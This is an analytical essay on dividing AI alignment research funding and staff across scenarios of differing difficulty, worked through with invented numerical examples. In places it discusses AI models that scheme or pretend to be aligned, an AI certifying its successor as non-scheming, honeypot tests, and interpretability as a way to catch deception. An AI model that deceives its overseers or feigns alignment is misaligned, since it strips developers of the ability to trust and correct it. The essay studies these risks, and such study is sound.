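Some decisions cannot be split between options. The Thames Estuary 2100 project, an example in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, had to plan London's flood defences for a century of uncertain sea levels. Walls that were too low would leave historic areas open to flooding, and walls that were too high would waste billions of pounds. Building half the wall high and half low would be useless, so the wall itself had to be robust. Research budgets can usually be split, but a field may still be unable to assemble the right set of specialists.

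If nobody is qualified to work on specialist B, the choice is between A, which yields 10 in scenario 1 and 0 in scenario 2, and the broad agenda, which yields 4 in both. A has the higher expected value if scenario 1 has a probability above 40%. Maximin puts the whole budget into the broad agenda, while minimax regret splits it. Manski gives a minimax-regret formula for dividing people between a treatment with a known result and a new one with an uncertain result. The new treatment's share is its best possible result minus the known result, divided by the gap between its best and worst possible results. Here A is the new treatment, so it gets (10 − 4)/(10 − 0), or 60% of the budget, and the broad agenda gets 40%.

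Specialist agendas may also exist but get the wrong shares of funding. If funders follow fashion and give 90% of the money to A and 10% to B, the set is worth 9 in scenario 1 and 1 in scenario 2. The broad agenda would then have a higher expected value if the probability of scenario 1 were below 37.5%. But moving money to B until the split is even would beat the broad agenda at any probability. The broad agenda is therefore useful to funders who cannot correct the mix, perhaps because they do not control the rest of the field's money or cannot find people to hire.

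A bad mix does less damage if the field can correct it later. Manski (2025) illustrates this in *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* with a school district that tries a summer programme to prepare pupils for high school. At first nobody knows how well the programme works, and his formula assigns 32.5% of pupils to it. As good results arrive over the next four years, the share rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%. Manski notes that this approach is possible when a planner treats one group after another.

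In the example with two scenarios, suppose the organisation learns which one is true after spending half its budget, and can then move its people. An even split would have added 2.5 points by then, and spending the other half on the right specialist agenda would add 5 more, for a total of 7.5 in either scenario. A broad agenda that added 6 points would beat a fixed even split but lose to one that could be changed halfway. The organisation would do better still by starting with the broad agenda and then moving to the right specialist agenda, which would add 8 points in total.

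Moving researchers may be difficult, because those who have spent years on one method cannot quickly become experts in another. Clear evidence of a bad scenario may also come very late, as Anthropic warned, and the field would then have to rely on whatever work it has already done. In that case, a broad agenda that helps more than the available mix of specialists should keep its funding throughout. One that helps less could still be worth funding if the mix is badly unbalanced and nobody will have time to fix it.

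## How other people's work changes an agenda's value

Adding up the gains from several agendas gives the right total only if no two of them solve the same problem. Once one agenda has solved a problem, a second solution may add nothing, so an agenda's value depends on what everyone else is doing. Critics of broad agendas therefore have a serious objection. If every scenario has a specialist agenda that works better, a broad agenda could be useful in all of them and still never make the difference between success and failure.

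### When a second success adds nothing

Suppose that in one scenario the best specialist agenda has a 60% chance of solving alignment and a broad agenda has a 30% chance (both figures are invented). One success is enough, so the broad agenda adds only the cases in which it succeeds and the specialist agenda fails.

| How the two successes are related | Both succeed | At least one succeeds | Broad agenda adds |
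|---|---|---|---|
| The broad agenda succeeds only where the specialist fails | 0% | 90% | 30 points |
| The successes are independent | 18% | 72% | 12 points |
| The broad agenda succeeds only where the specialist does | 30% | 60% | 0 points |

In the last row, the broad agenda offers a funder no protection, even though the correlation between the two successes is only about 0.53.

Crowding alone does not favour specialists. Once the field has two specialists, each with an independent 60% chance of success, the broad agenda would add only 4.8 percentage points and a third such specialist only 9.6. The broad agenda is therefore still worth half as much as a new specialist, as it was when the field was empty. The critics are right only if the broad agenda is more likely than a new specialist to fail in the same cases as the existing ones. This is likely if it is a weaker version of their methods,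 and less likely if it depends on different assumptions.

A broad agenda is also worth more when the field has a gap that no specialist can fill. Suppose there are two equally likely scenarios and only the first has a specialist. If the broad agenda's success is independent of the specialist's, the broad agenda adds 12 points in the first scenario and 30 in the second, for an average of 21.

How much real agendas overlap is an empirical question that researchers have only begun to study. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. They are testing "defence in depth", the strategy of combining several imperfect protections so that some hold when others fail. If all the techniques failed under the same conditions, combining them would protect no better than using one.

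*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the same weakness in evidence, using the example of an AI that writes ten papers, each supporting the conclusion that its successor is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). The papers may share assumptions and methods, and their reviewers may share biases, so the ten papers can be much weaker evidence than ten independent results.

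According to the paper, checking for correlations in pairs is also not enough. Suppose agendas A and B each have an independent 50% chance of success, and C succeeds only if exactly one of them does. C's success is uncorrelated with A's and with B's, but C never succeeds when both A and B fail, so it adds nothing to the chance that at least one agenda succeeds. The example is contrived, but a funder who compares a new agenda with each existing one separately could overvalue it for the same reason.

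### Dividing researchers by probability

One simple rule is to divide researchers between scenarios in proportion to their probability. Someone who thinks alignment is 75% likely to be hard, 20% likely to be easy and 5% likely to be solved by default would assign 75% of researchers to the hard scenario. Taken literally, the rule would also assign 5% to the default scenario, where there is nothing to do. The calculation below is more favorable to the rule because it assumes that research could still help in that scenario.

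Let *p* be a scenario's probability, *x* the share of researchers who work on it, and *f(x)* the gain they produce if that scenario is the real one. The aim is to maximise the sum of *p* × *f(x)* over all scenarios. If one more researcher would add more expected gain in one scenario than in another, moving a researcher from the second to the first raises the total. At the best split, *p* × *f′(x)* is therefore the same in every scenario that gets any researchers, where *f′(x)* is the rate at which the gain rises with *x*.

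The best division of effort depends on how quickly returns diminish. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of effort adds the same amount, and *f′(x)* is 1/*x*. Then *p*/*x* has to be equal everywhere, so the shares are proportional to the probabilities. With square-root returns, doubling the gain takes four times the effort, and the shares are proportional to the squares of the probabilities.

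| Returns to effort | Best share is proportional to | Hard (75%) | Easy (20%) | Solved by default (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/*x* (diminish faster than logarithmic) | √*p* | 56% | 29% | 15% |
| Logarithmic | *p* | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Square root | *p*² | 93% | 7% | 0.4% |
| Linear | (likeliest scenario takes all) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Using the wrong rule often reduces the gain only slightly. With square-root returns, the proportional split achieves 96% of the best possible gain, and so does putting everyone on the hard scenario. With linear returns, the proportional split achieves 81%.

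A bigger weakness of the proportional rule is its assumption that the same effort would achieve the same gain in every scenario. In the shared example, the rule would put 40% of researchers on the intermediate scenario. But if each doubling of effort adds the same log-odds in every scenario, the gain in percentage points also depends on the slope of the success curve. The best share for the intermediate scenario is then about 94%, as long as the gains are small. Splitting researchers by probability works well only if research can change the outcome about equally in each scenario.

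The rule also applies to the field as a whole, not to each organisation in it. Suppose that of 900 researchers, 600 already work on the hard scenario, 240 on the easy one and 60 on the default one, and an organisation can hire 100 more. The proportional target for 1,000 people is 750, 200 and 50, so all 100 should work on the hard scenario. An organisation that copied the proportional split would assign 25 of them to the easy and default scenarios, which already have too many researchers.

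Splitting researchers in proportion to each scenario's probability can fail when an agenda needs a minimum number of people. If there are 100 researchers, three scenarios with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and agendas that achieve nothing with fewer than 60 people, the proportional split leaves every agenda too small. Concentrating on the likeliest scenario would cover that one. When the minimum is low, it can be better to spread people more evenly than the proportional split does. If 30 people are enough and more add nothing, the field should put 30 on each scenario even with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5%, because the proportional split would cover only the first.

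### Kitcher's model of divided labour

Philosophers of science have studied this problem for decades. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule, either by X-ray crystallography or by building models through guesswork. Everyone agrees crystallography is more promising. But if each chemist sensibly chooses it, nobody builds models, and the community won't find the structure if crystallography fails.

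In one version of the model, *n* researchers give a method a chance of success of *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)). Here *p* is the method's ceiling, the chance it would have with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly it responds to effort. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods never both succeed. The community does best when one more person would add the same amount to either method, which puts this many of its *N* researchers on the better one:

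n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 100 researchers, the ceilings are 60% and 30%, and *k* is 0.1, so every ten people close about 63% of a method's remaining gap to its ceiling. The best split puts about 53 people on the better method and 47 on the other. This gives an 89% chance of success, compared with 60% if everyone works on the better method. The split is nearly even because 50 people are enough to bring either method close to its ceiling. If every ten people closed less than about 7% of the gap, all 100 should work on the better method.

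The 89% figure depends heavily on the two methods' successes not overlapping. If they were independent, the best split would move only slightly, to about 56 to 44, but the chance of success would fall to 72%. If the weaker method could succeed only where the stronger one did, and was no quicker to respond, nobody should use it.

Kitcher also argued that selfish motives can improve the division. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. Some researchers will choose the weaker method because fewer people are competing there. In the example they settle at about 68 to 32, which still gives an 89% chance of success. This is not the exact optimum because researchers compare each person's average share of a method's chance of success, while the best division for the community depends on how much one more person would add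 to that chance.

In a second version of the model, progress is slow until a method has a critical mass of researchers. A large community can get stuck on a popular method because nobody gains by being the first to leave it. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. A funder who hires ten people for a neglected agenda has much the same effect.

The model assumes that researchers know a lot about each other. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) tested this assumption with 500 simulated scientists who chose between an easier and a harder project. The simulation rewarded each scientist for how much they added to a project's chance of success, a scheme proposed by the philosopher Michael Strevens. Each scientist saw only the choices of those within a certain radius on a map, where distance represented how easily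 they could communicate.

With a viewing radius of about 24 units, the scientists could see everyone and divided themselves well between the easier and harder projects. At 12 units or less, most worked on the easier project, and below 7 nobody worked on the harder one. Scientists who could not see how many others had chosen the easier project overestimated what their own work would add to it.

Muldoon and Weisberg then let the scientists disagree about how easy the projects were, while keeping their beliefs correct on average. Up to 7% chose the wrong project, or nearly 12% when the projects differed more in ease. These errors also favoured the easier project, but with only 50 scientists, about 17% wrongly chose the harder one.

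They also doubt that a project has an objective chance of success. Chemists who explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist, had no chance of finding the real principles. A figure such as 25% must then be a personal estimate, and researchers' estimates will differ. This objection fits alignment well, because how hard alignment is has probably already been determined, though nobody knows the answer. The best split therefore depends on whose probabilities the field uses, and offering a prize can't settle whose to use.

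### Where alignment researchers work

Published staff counts could reduce the first kind of error. The broadest is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers about 70 agendas and estimates the number of full-time staff for many of them.

| Agenda | What it involves | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjusting models until their outputs improve | Over 500 |
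| Reverse engineering | Working out a network's internal algorithms | 100–200 |
| Safeguards | Filters and monitors around a finished model | Over 100 |
| Control | Getting useful work from a model that may be hostile | 5–50 |
| Natural abstractions | A theory of how minds form concepts | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of aligned agents | 3 |

The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so the figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. They also can't be added up to a total, because the same person can appear under several agendas.

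The review also guesses what level of difficulty some agendas target. Of the 34 agendas with a guess in the published list, 14 target the worst case, 10 a pessimistic case and 6 an average one, and 4 are mixed. These counts may overstate the field's commitment to hard scenarios, because many of the agendas are small. The 13 worst-case agendas with staff estimates have between about 230 and 675 people in total, even with some people counted twice. Iterative alignment alone may have as many, and the review describes it as relying on optimistic assumptions, such as that deception is hard for models and progress will be smooth.

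A second count gives different results. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 604 people in active technical safety organisations. It puts 122 of them (20%) under interpretability, 100 (17%) under evaluations, 82 (14%) under the safety of language models and 8 (1%) under agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are. Another 190 are in a miscellaneous category. Each organisation gets only one category, so all 40 people counted at Anthropic appear under interpretability, although the company also does much other safety research. One commenter suspected that the total was too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

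The two sources differ mostly in whom they count. Arb Research includes the company teams that train models to behave well, while the other counts people who work full time on safety. Theoretical agendas are tiny under either definition. If returns were logarithmic and two agendas were equally promising, a researcher would add about 100 times as much by joining an agenda with 5 people as by joining one with 500. A small agenda might then be the better choice even if it were much less promising. But an agenda may be small because informed people doubt it or because few people have the skills. And if an agenda needs a minimum number of researchers to make progress, the first recruit may be no use until twenty have joined.

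*Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) stresses training and recruitment because scientists cannot easily switch methods. Arb Research thinks the field is growing by around 20% a year, so new researchers could gradually correct an imbalance.

Funding is harder to trace than staffing. Arb Research's review names many funders but does not add up their spending. It links to a call for proposals in which Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, offered $40 million across 21 research areas, but the total does not show how much each area received. At the five large AI companies the review compares, safety teams make up less than 5% of staff, and at one less than 1%.

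### Work that companies would do anyway

Counting researchers shows who is working on a problem now, but an outside funder also needs to know who would work on it without the funder's help. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make models follow instructions, resist manipulation by users and avoid embarrassing mistakes. This helps explain why industry pays for most iterative alignment and safeguards work.

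If an outside project would add 2 percentage points to the overall chance of success, but there is an 80% chance that companies would do the same work in time, its expected contribution is 0.4 points. A neglected project that would add only 0.5 points, with a 10% chance that someone else would do it, has an expected contribution of 0.45 points.

*Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* turns this into a general rule. The essay calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. They are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, until its legible problems appear solved, but there is a high risk that they will go ahead despite illegible ones. The essay concludes that extra work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, partly because solving them brings powerful AI closer. *Illegible and Legible problems both exist in AI safety research*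 gives the simpler reason that people will probably solve the legible problems by default before AI becomes dangerous.

The argument is convincing for faults that annoy customers, but weaker for serious problems that everybody can see. The hacking by OpenAI's agents showed that a fault can be obvious in principle and still cause harm before anyone fixes it. A company may also understand a problem but be unable to solve it in time. Companies also pay for some work with no obvious commercial use. For example, Google funds research on debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides so that people can judge their claims. Arb Research classes this as worst-case work. Before calling an agenda neglected, a funder should find out what the companies' own safety teams plan to do.

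Companies are most likely to duplicate the least valuable part of a broad agenda, which is the help it gives when alignment is easy. In the shared example, that help is worth only 0.03 of the agenda's 1.06 points. But if companies would also supply half of the agenda's help in the intermediate scenario, its gain would fall by half, to about 0.53 points.

### Tools that many agendas share

Other people's work can also make an agenda more valuable. If an agenda produces a tool that makes 100 researchers 5% more productive, the tool is worth about five extra researchers. With 1,000 users, it would be worth about fifty. The tool gains value as the field grows, unlike a rival solution, which loses value. This is the best argument for some broad agendas, and people often make it for interpretability. Such an agenda can be worth pursuing because it helps other agendas that might solve alignment,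 even if it would not do so itself in any scenario.

The staff who build a tool could have done research themselves, so the tool has to save more work than they put in. Arb Research estimates that 15–30 people work on open tools that use AI to explain and test other AIs, partly to improve the whole field's work. If the 604 technical researchers in the other count all used these tools, they would have to become roughly 2.5–5% more productive for the effort to break even. That seems achievable, but only if most of them use the tools. If only 100 did, they would have to become 15–30% more productive.

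A tool also reproduces the field's existing priorities. Suppose returns are logarithmic, the hard scenario is 75% likely, and only 20 of 100 researchers work on it. Five new researchers working on the hard scenario would add more than three times as much value as a tool that made all 100 people 5% more productive, because most of the tool's users work on less important scenarios. The tool is worth five well-placed researchers only when the field already divides its researchers well among scenarios. Its builders can partly correct for this by designing it for the neglected agendas first.

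Shared tools can also increase overlap between agendas. If every group relies on the same method to detect deception, a model that evades that method may go undetected by all of them. In the earlier example, the specialist agenda had a 60% chance of success and the broad agenda had an independent 30% chance. Suppose a shared tool raises these chances to 63% and 31.5%, but both agendas now depend on it so heavily that the broad one succeeds only where the specialist one does. The chance that at least one succeeds then falls from 72% to 63%, although each agenda has improved. A field that adopts a common tool should therefore keep funding some groups to check important results without it.

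## Research that helps in one scenario and harms in another

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that an agenda does no harm. But some research raises the chance of a good outcome in one scenario and lowers it in another.

In another invented example, a cheap training method removes the faults people can see in current models. It raises the chance of a good outcome by 2 percentage points if alignment is easy and by 4 if alignment is intermediate, but lowers it by 3 if alignment is hard.

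| Scenario | Effect in points | Contribution at 30%, 40%, 30% | Contribution at 10%, 20%, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +2 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Intermediate | +4 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| Hard | −3 | −0.9 | −2.1 |
| Total | | +1.3 | −1.1 |

Two organisations could agree about what the method does and still disagree about whether anyone should develop it. If the probabilities of the easy and intermediate scenarios stay in a ratio of 3 to 4, the method does more harm than good once the hard scenario is more than about 51% likely.

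In the shared example, success in the hard scenario starts at 1%, so it cannot fall by 3 points. But that 1% leaves out the chance that people avoid catastrophe by not building the system. If that chance were 20%, and the method's apparent success cut it to 17%, the loss would be about 3 points. When alignment is hard, research may therefore do most of its harm by changing what people decide to build. (The easy scenario would also have to start slightly below 99% to leave room for a gain of 2.)

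### Three ways research can do harm

The first is false assurance. In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, Sammy Martin points out that a technique that works as designed but is too weak to align a very powerful AI will still make a system look aligned for a while. That impression is correct if alignment is easy, but if alignment is hard, it leads people to rely on a system they should not trust. Anthropic expects this ambiguity from its own oversight research, which should produce models that appear aligned even in very hard tests if it succeeds.

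Research can also bring deployment forward. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development goes twice as fast, companies replace each generation of AI in half the time, so researchers can use it for safety work only half as long. They will have made less progress on safety by the time any given level of capability arrives. If alignment is easy, the lost progress matters little, and people get the benefits of AI sooner.

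Finally, safety research can speed up capability progress. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives the example of truthfulness, which some people consider a safety goal, although making models more truthful predictably makes them more capable in general. Even research meant only to explain models can have this effect. In 2023, a commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* noted that the designers of Hyena, a Stanford architecture that processes long texts with less computation, had credited interpretability research with inspiring their work.

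### Martin's warning

Martin thinks strategies that are strongly beneficial, or even necessary, in an easy scenario can cause an existential catastrophe in a hard one. Constitutional AI, at level 3 of his ten-level scale, is an example. If it is enough to align AI, a company that improves it and uses it widely is solving the problem. If alignment requires a theory worked out in advance, the same improvement at best takes researchers away from developing that theory, and at worst makes AI more capable while hiding its misalignment. Martin suggests this is why people tend to think that everyone more optimistic than they are is "just working on capabilities".

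Despite his warning, he thinks people should be less confident that work on Constitutional AI does more harm than good, because nobody knows how difficult alignment is. He also describes Olah's rule of supporting any method that goes beyond current safety research, would otherwise get no attention and would reduce the risk in some scenario.

Martin asked his readers whether this was the right response to the uncertainty. The rule seems too lenient. The training method in the table would pass at either set of probabilities if nobody else were working on it, because the rule never subtracts the 3 points. Uncertainty about difficulty should also make people less confident that such work does good.

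### The trade-off objection to Anthropic

Including something for every scenario is not enough if the parts of a portfolio work against each other. A reader raised this objection in 2023 in the discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*. Building larger models quickly is fairly safe if deception is easy to spot and alignment needs little effort, but very risky if alignment is nearly impossible or deception appears abruptly. The reader cited an Anthropic paper in which models almost always failed at three-digit addition until a slightly larger one got 80% right. He or she wanted Anthropic to stop scaling and find out how new abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

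Another commenter worried that, if estimates of difficulty vary, the organisations that take such risks will be the ones that happen to be too optimistic. Suppose ten organisations could develop a harmful method, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial and developing it. The chance that at least one does so is about 65%.

Nobody from Anthropic answered the trade-off objection directly in the discussion. Another reader replied that the company expected to make progress more easily in scenarios that were not too hard. That reply explains where the research does most good, but not how much harm it might do elsewhere. Olah did describe one safeguard, saying that Anthropic considers no research area automatically safe to publish and weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI. This limits what other developers learn from Anthropic's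 research, but not Anthropic's own scaling.

Anthropic's main answer, in the statement the reader was criticising, was that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that convincing evidence of danger would probably have to come from large models. Research for pessimistic scenarios would then need large models too. This is a good reason to study the most capable models, but a weaker reason for a company to make them more capable itself. Anthropic also said that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it, which kept much of the research benefit without bringing deployment forward.

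More recently, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has moved closer to the reader's position. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in September he called for slower capability development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. However, some of what the reader wanted may no longer be possible. A commenter looking back in 2026 expected the next gains in ability to be too vague to study as cleanly as how a model learns to add.

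### Wei Dai's argument about legible problems

In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Wei Dai argues against working on legible problems, the ones that company leaders and policymakers can recognise, because doing so could lead to earlier deployment.

1. Leaders will probably wait until a legible problem appears solved, so the problem delays deployment.
2. Solving it removes the delay.
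3. Illegible problems delay nothing, so researchers now have less time to solve them.
4. If one of those problems could cause a catastrophe, the lost time may do more harm than the solution does good.

An invented case shows how solving a real problem can have negative value. Suppose AI will go well only if researchers solve one legible and one illegible problem before deployment. Leaders will wait for a solution to the legible problem, which will take five years, but not for a solution to the illegible one. Each year adds 10 percentage points to the chance of solving the illegible problem, so the chance of a good outcome is 50%. If an extra team solves the legible problem a year early, leaders deploy after four years and the chance falls to 40%. The early solution does nothing to offset this loss, because leaders would have waited for the legible problem to be solved anyway. If there were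 no illegible problem, the team's work would bring the benefits of AI forward by a year.

Working on illegible problems does not have this drawback. Dai considers making them legible even more valuable than trying to solve them, because leaders who recognise a problem would wait for a solution, while those who don't are unlikely to adopt one. Once a problem becomes legible, however, further work on solving it may go from helpful to harmful if other problems are still illegible.

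Dai at first avoided giving examples of illegible problems because readers might dismiss them as not real. A later list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes AI manipulating people unintentionally and AIs coordinating so well that power and resources become concentrated.

### Replies to Dai

Several commenters doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. Dai replied that the argument still applies to any problem that would delay deployment, such as a model's willingness to help terrorists build biological weapons. The reasoning stays the same, but it counts against less research.

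Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic made Dai uneasy and prompted the essay. A commenter thought the company would be extremely unlikely to slow down because of a poor model specification, the document that sets out how its AI should behave. If so, Carlsmith could improve the document without bringing deployment any closer.

Suppose leaders in the invented case will deploy after four years whatever happens, and the extra team raises the chance of solving the legible problem by then from 60% to 80%. The chance of solving the illegible problem is still 40%, so the chance of solving both rises from 24% to 32%. The team therefore raises the chance of solving both by 8 percentage points if leaders do not wait, and lowers it by 10 if they do. On average it does harm only if leaders are more than about 44% likely to wait.

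Dai acknowledged that legibility also comes in degrees. A commenter argued that when people only partly understand a problem, trying to solve it is probably a good way to help them understand it. Failed attempts may even delay deployment. Another commenter gave the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. If defences against them keep failing, policymakers have a stronger reason to be cautious.

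A third reply is that researchers can work on problems that companies overlook now but will recognise before they deploy dangerous AI. A commenter found this idea in a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, who imagined a company close to building transformative AI, with rivals not far behind, and asked what research done now would improve its alignment plan. By Dai's logic, having the solution ready could still shorten the final delay. But with rivals that close, the company probably could not delay long anyway, so preparing the solution in advance is likely to do more good than harm.

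The argument also leaves out tractability. One commenter thought the best time to work on a problem might be just after it becomes legible, when researchers can demonstrate it in experiments. In Dai's restatement, Paul Christiano defends training on human feedback on the grounds that solving legible problems builds the knowledge and skills needed for less legible ones. Dai would ask him whether working on even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable. John Wentworth disagreed with Dai about the main danger. He worried less about false confidence than about methods that make the illegible problems worse, above all training on human feedback.

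### How companies respond to safety progress

Economic models do not settle whether safety progress makes companies more careful. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can race, pause or develop AI at any speed in between. If the more capable firm gets ahead of a moving safety threshold, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

In the simplest version, the risk is a constant rate λ whenever capabilities are ahead of the threshold. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum development speed, and α − β the rate at which profits grow when both firms advance together. Two equally capable firms at the threshold would both do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing if:

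λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

Raising *g* from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the required risk to a quarter, because firms that wait for safety give up less growth. Faster safety progress therefore favours restraint, the opposite of Dai's concern. But the firms can see exactly where the threshold is, so the model has no illegible problems. Fudenberg and Koh also find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

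Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes risk compensation, in which people take more risks because an activity has become safer. Fairly cautious companies may use a safer method to build riskier, more capable systems and beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole safety gain. Companies that are already reckless have little performance left to gain, so a safer method reduces the risk. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a safety improvement would increase the total risk in practice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) concludes that risk compensation can weaken or reverse safety gains when competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies.

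*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* puts much more weight on the danger from reckless companies. It argues that cautious companies will adopt new safeguards and slow down, while reckless ones will ignore them and take the lead. The disagreement is mostly about adoption, since Modeling Cooperation assumes that every company learns how to make its systems safer at fairly low cost. A cheap method that also improves products will probably spread, but an expensive test may not unless governments require it. Whether an agenda helps or harms can therefore depend on regulation and competition as well as on how hard alignment is.

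### Could any agenda pass a no-harm test?

The strict test allows no harm in any scenario, where harm means a worse outcome than there would have been without the work. Doing nothing therefore always passes. Almost any effective work would fail if people counted every scenario they could imagine.

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) describe a climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk, which would only help her climb higher and fall further. Similarly, if AI is certain to fail, safety measures that postpone the first failure may mean that a more powerful system fails and does more damage. The argument also requires that later failures be worse on average. People might instead prevent failure altogether, limit the damage or learn from it. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that these responses would be enough, partly because safety has to be nearly perfect, whereas a system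 can do damage without being precise. They allow that handles on the cliff, which make a fall both less likely and less severe, might be a good idea. But much preventive safety research would fail the strict test if it had to help in even one scenario where failure is certain.

Alternatives to technical research have the same problem. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delaying superintelligence gives people more time to work on alignment, but also exposes them for longer to other dangers that superintelligence could reduce, such as engineered pathogens. If alignment were easy, a delay would therefore tend to increase the total risk. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that weak rules can reduce safety if they apply only to companies adapting AI for particular uses. In its model, stronger rules that also cover the original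 developers can improve both safety and performance.

A weaker test, which prohibits only serious harm, is more useful but needs a limit on how much harm is allowed. The training method described at the start would pass if the limit were a loss of 5 points in any scenario and fail if it were 2. Either limit would give the same result whether the hard scenario was 30% or 70% likely. Multiplying the loss by the probability would fix this, but the test would then need the probability estimates it was supposed to avoid.

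Researchers can check for some kinds of harm without knowing how hard alignment is. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends that they report a project's effect on general capabilities alongside its safety results, and preferably avoid any such effect. *Safetywashing* (2024) says developers should claim to have improved safety only if they have made differential progress, which means improving safety more than greater capability alone would. These checks address faster capability progress and some false assurance, but they do little about earlier deployment, because a method that adds nothing to a model's abilities could still lead a company's board to release the model sooner.

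The weaker test is most useful for redesigning an agenda. Suppose the developers of the training method publish its known failures and withhold details that would speed up other companies. The method then scores half a point lower in both the easy and intermediate scenarios, but its loss in the hard one shrinks from 3 points to 1. The expected gain rises from 1.3 points to 1.55 at the original probabilities, and from −1.1 to 0.15 at the pessimistic ones.

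Some real work could plausibly pass this kind of test. Anthropic plans to train dangerous traits only into models too weak to do serious harm. At the end of *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai suggests convincing decision-makers that there are probably important problems they cannot see, and that it is therefore very risky to deploy AI just because the visible ones look solved. If alignment proved easy, this advice could delay the benefits of AI, but a short delay would probably do little harm.

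An organisation might instead accept the 3-point loss and fund other work to make up for it in the hard scenario. This is less reliable if that work is meant to persuade governments to stop, because the training method's good results would make the warning harder to believe.

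## How interpretability fares under the test

Anthropic's original case for interpretability was narrower than the claim that it helps at every level of difficulty. In 2023, Anthropic said its interpretability research prioritized filling gaps left by other ways of checking a model's alignment. Its main example was a gap that matters only if alignment might be very hard.

If Anthropic's oversight research succeeded, even very hard tests, such as "honeypots" that tempt a model to reveal its misalignment, would not show whether a model was aligned or only pretending to be. The company thought telling the difference would be nearly impossible with other approaches but "merely very difficult" with interpretability.

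Interpretability helps more at some levels of difficulty than at others. If alignment is easy, the model is aligned, and looking inside it only confirms what the tests already showed. Anthropic made a big, risky bet that researchers could one day review a network much as programmers review code, and either find the unsafe parts or give strong guarantees of safety. By 2023 its researchers had found understandable mechanisms in vision models and small language models, including one that seemed to explain much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

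Researchers now claim many more uses for interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses monitoring, auditing and red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults). Dario Amodei has written that working out what models are thinking seems "a task of overriding importance".

With a list like that, it is easy to find a use in every scenario, but the uses need different tools. Monitors can catch misuse when alignment is easy, audits can find faults that developers can fix when it is intermediate, and evidence of deception can justify a halt when it is hard. A monitor that takes little enough compute to run on every conversation cannot give the guarantee that Anthropic hoped to get from a code review. Interpretability looks broad partly because one name covers several narrower agendas, and a funder who pays for one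 does not get the rest.

The broad claim that interpretability helps in every scenario is also harder to test than Anthropic's bet, which fails if nobody learns to distinguish aligned models from models that only pretend to be aligned. An agenda with a use in every scenario could fail at this, its most important use, and still appear to pass because of its other uses.

### What a warning is worth

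The job Anthropic described is still the best argument for usefulness across scenarios. A company that doesn't know which scenario it is in has a reason to find out, whatever the answer is. The value of information is how much better someone can expect a decision to turn out because they learned something before making it.

In an invented example, a company's new model has passed every test of its behaviour, but it is equally likely to be aligned or pretending to be. Deploying it is worth 1 if it is aligned and 0 if it isn't. Halting is worth 0.6 in both cases, because people avoid a catastrophe but go without the benefits. An interpretability tool catches 70% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 10% of aligned ones. The company can always deploy, always halt, or halt only when the tool flags the model.

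| | Always deploy | Always halt | Heed the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is aligned | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96 |
| The model is playing along | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.42 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.69 |

Following the tool is 0.19 better than always deploying and 0.09 better than always halting. Strictly, the value of information is 0.09, because a company without the tool should halt. The tool is worth 0.19 to a company that would otherwise have deployed.

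The tool works because each result is strong enough to change the decision. Of the models it flags, 87.5% are bad, so deploying one would be worth only 0.125 on average. Deploying a model it clears is worth more than halting, 0.75 on average, even though 25% of those models are bad. A perfect tool would raise the average to 0.8.

The 50% chance that the model is aligned could be split across the easy, intermediate and hard scenarios of the shared example, which have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. This split shows which scenarios the gain comes from.

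| Scenario | Chance that the model is aligned | Always deploy | Always halt | Heed the tool |
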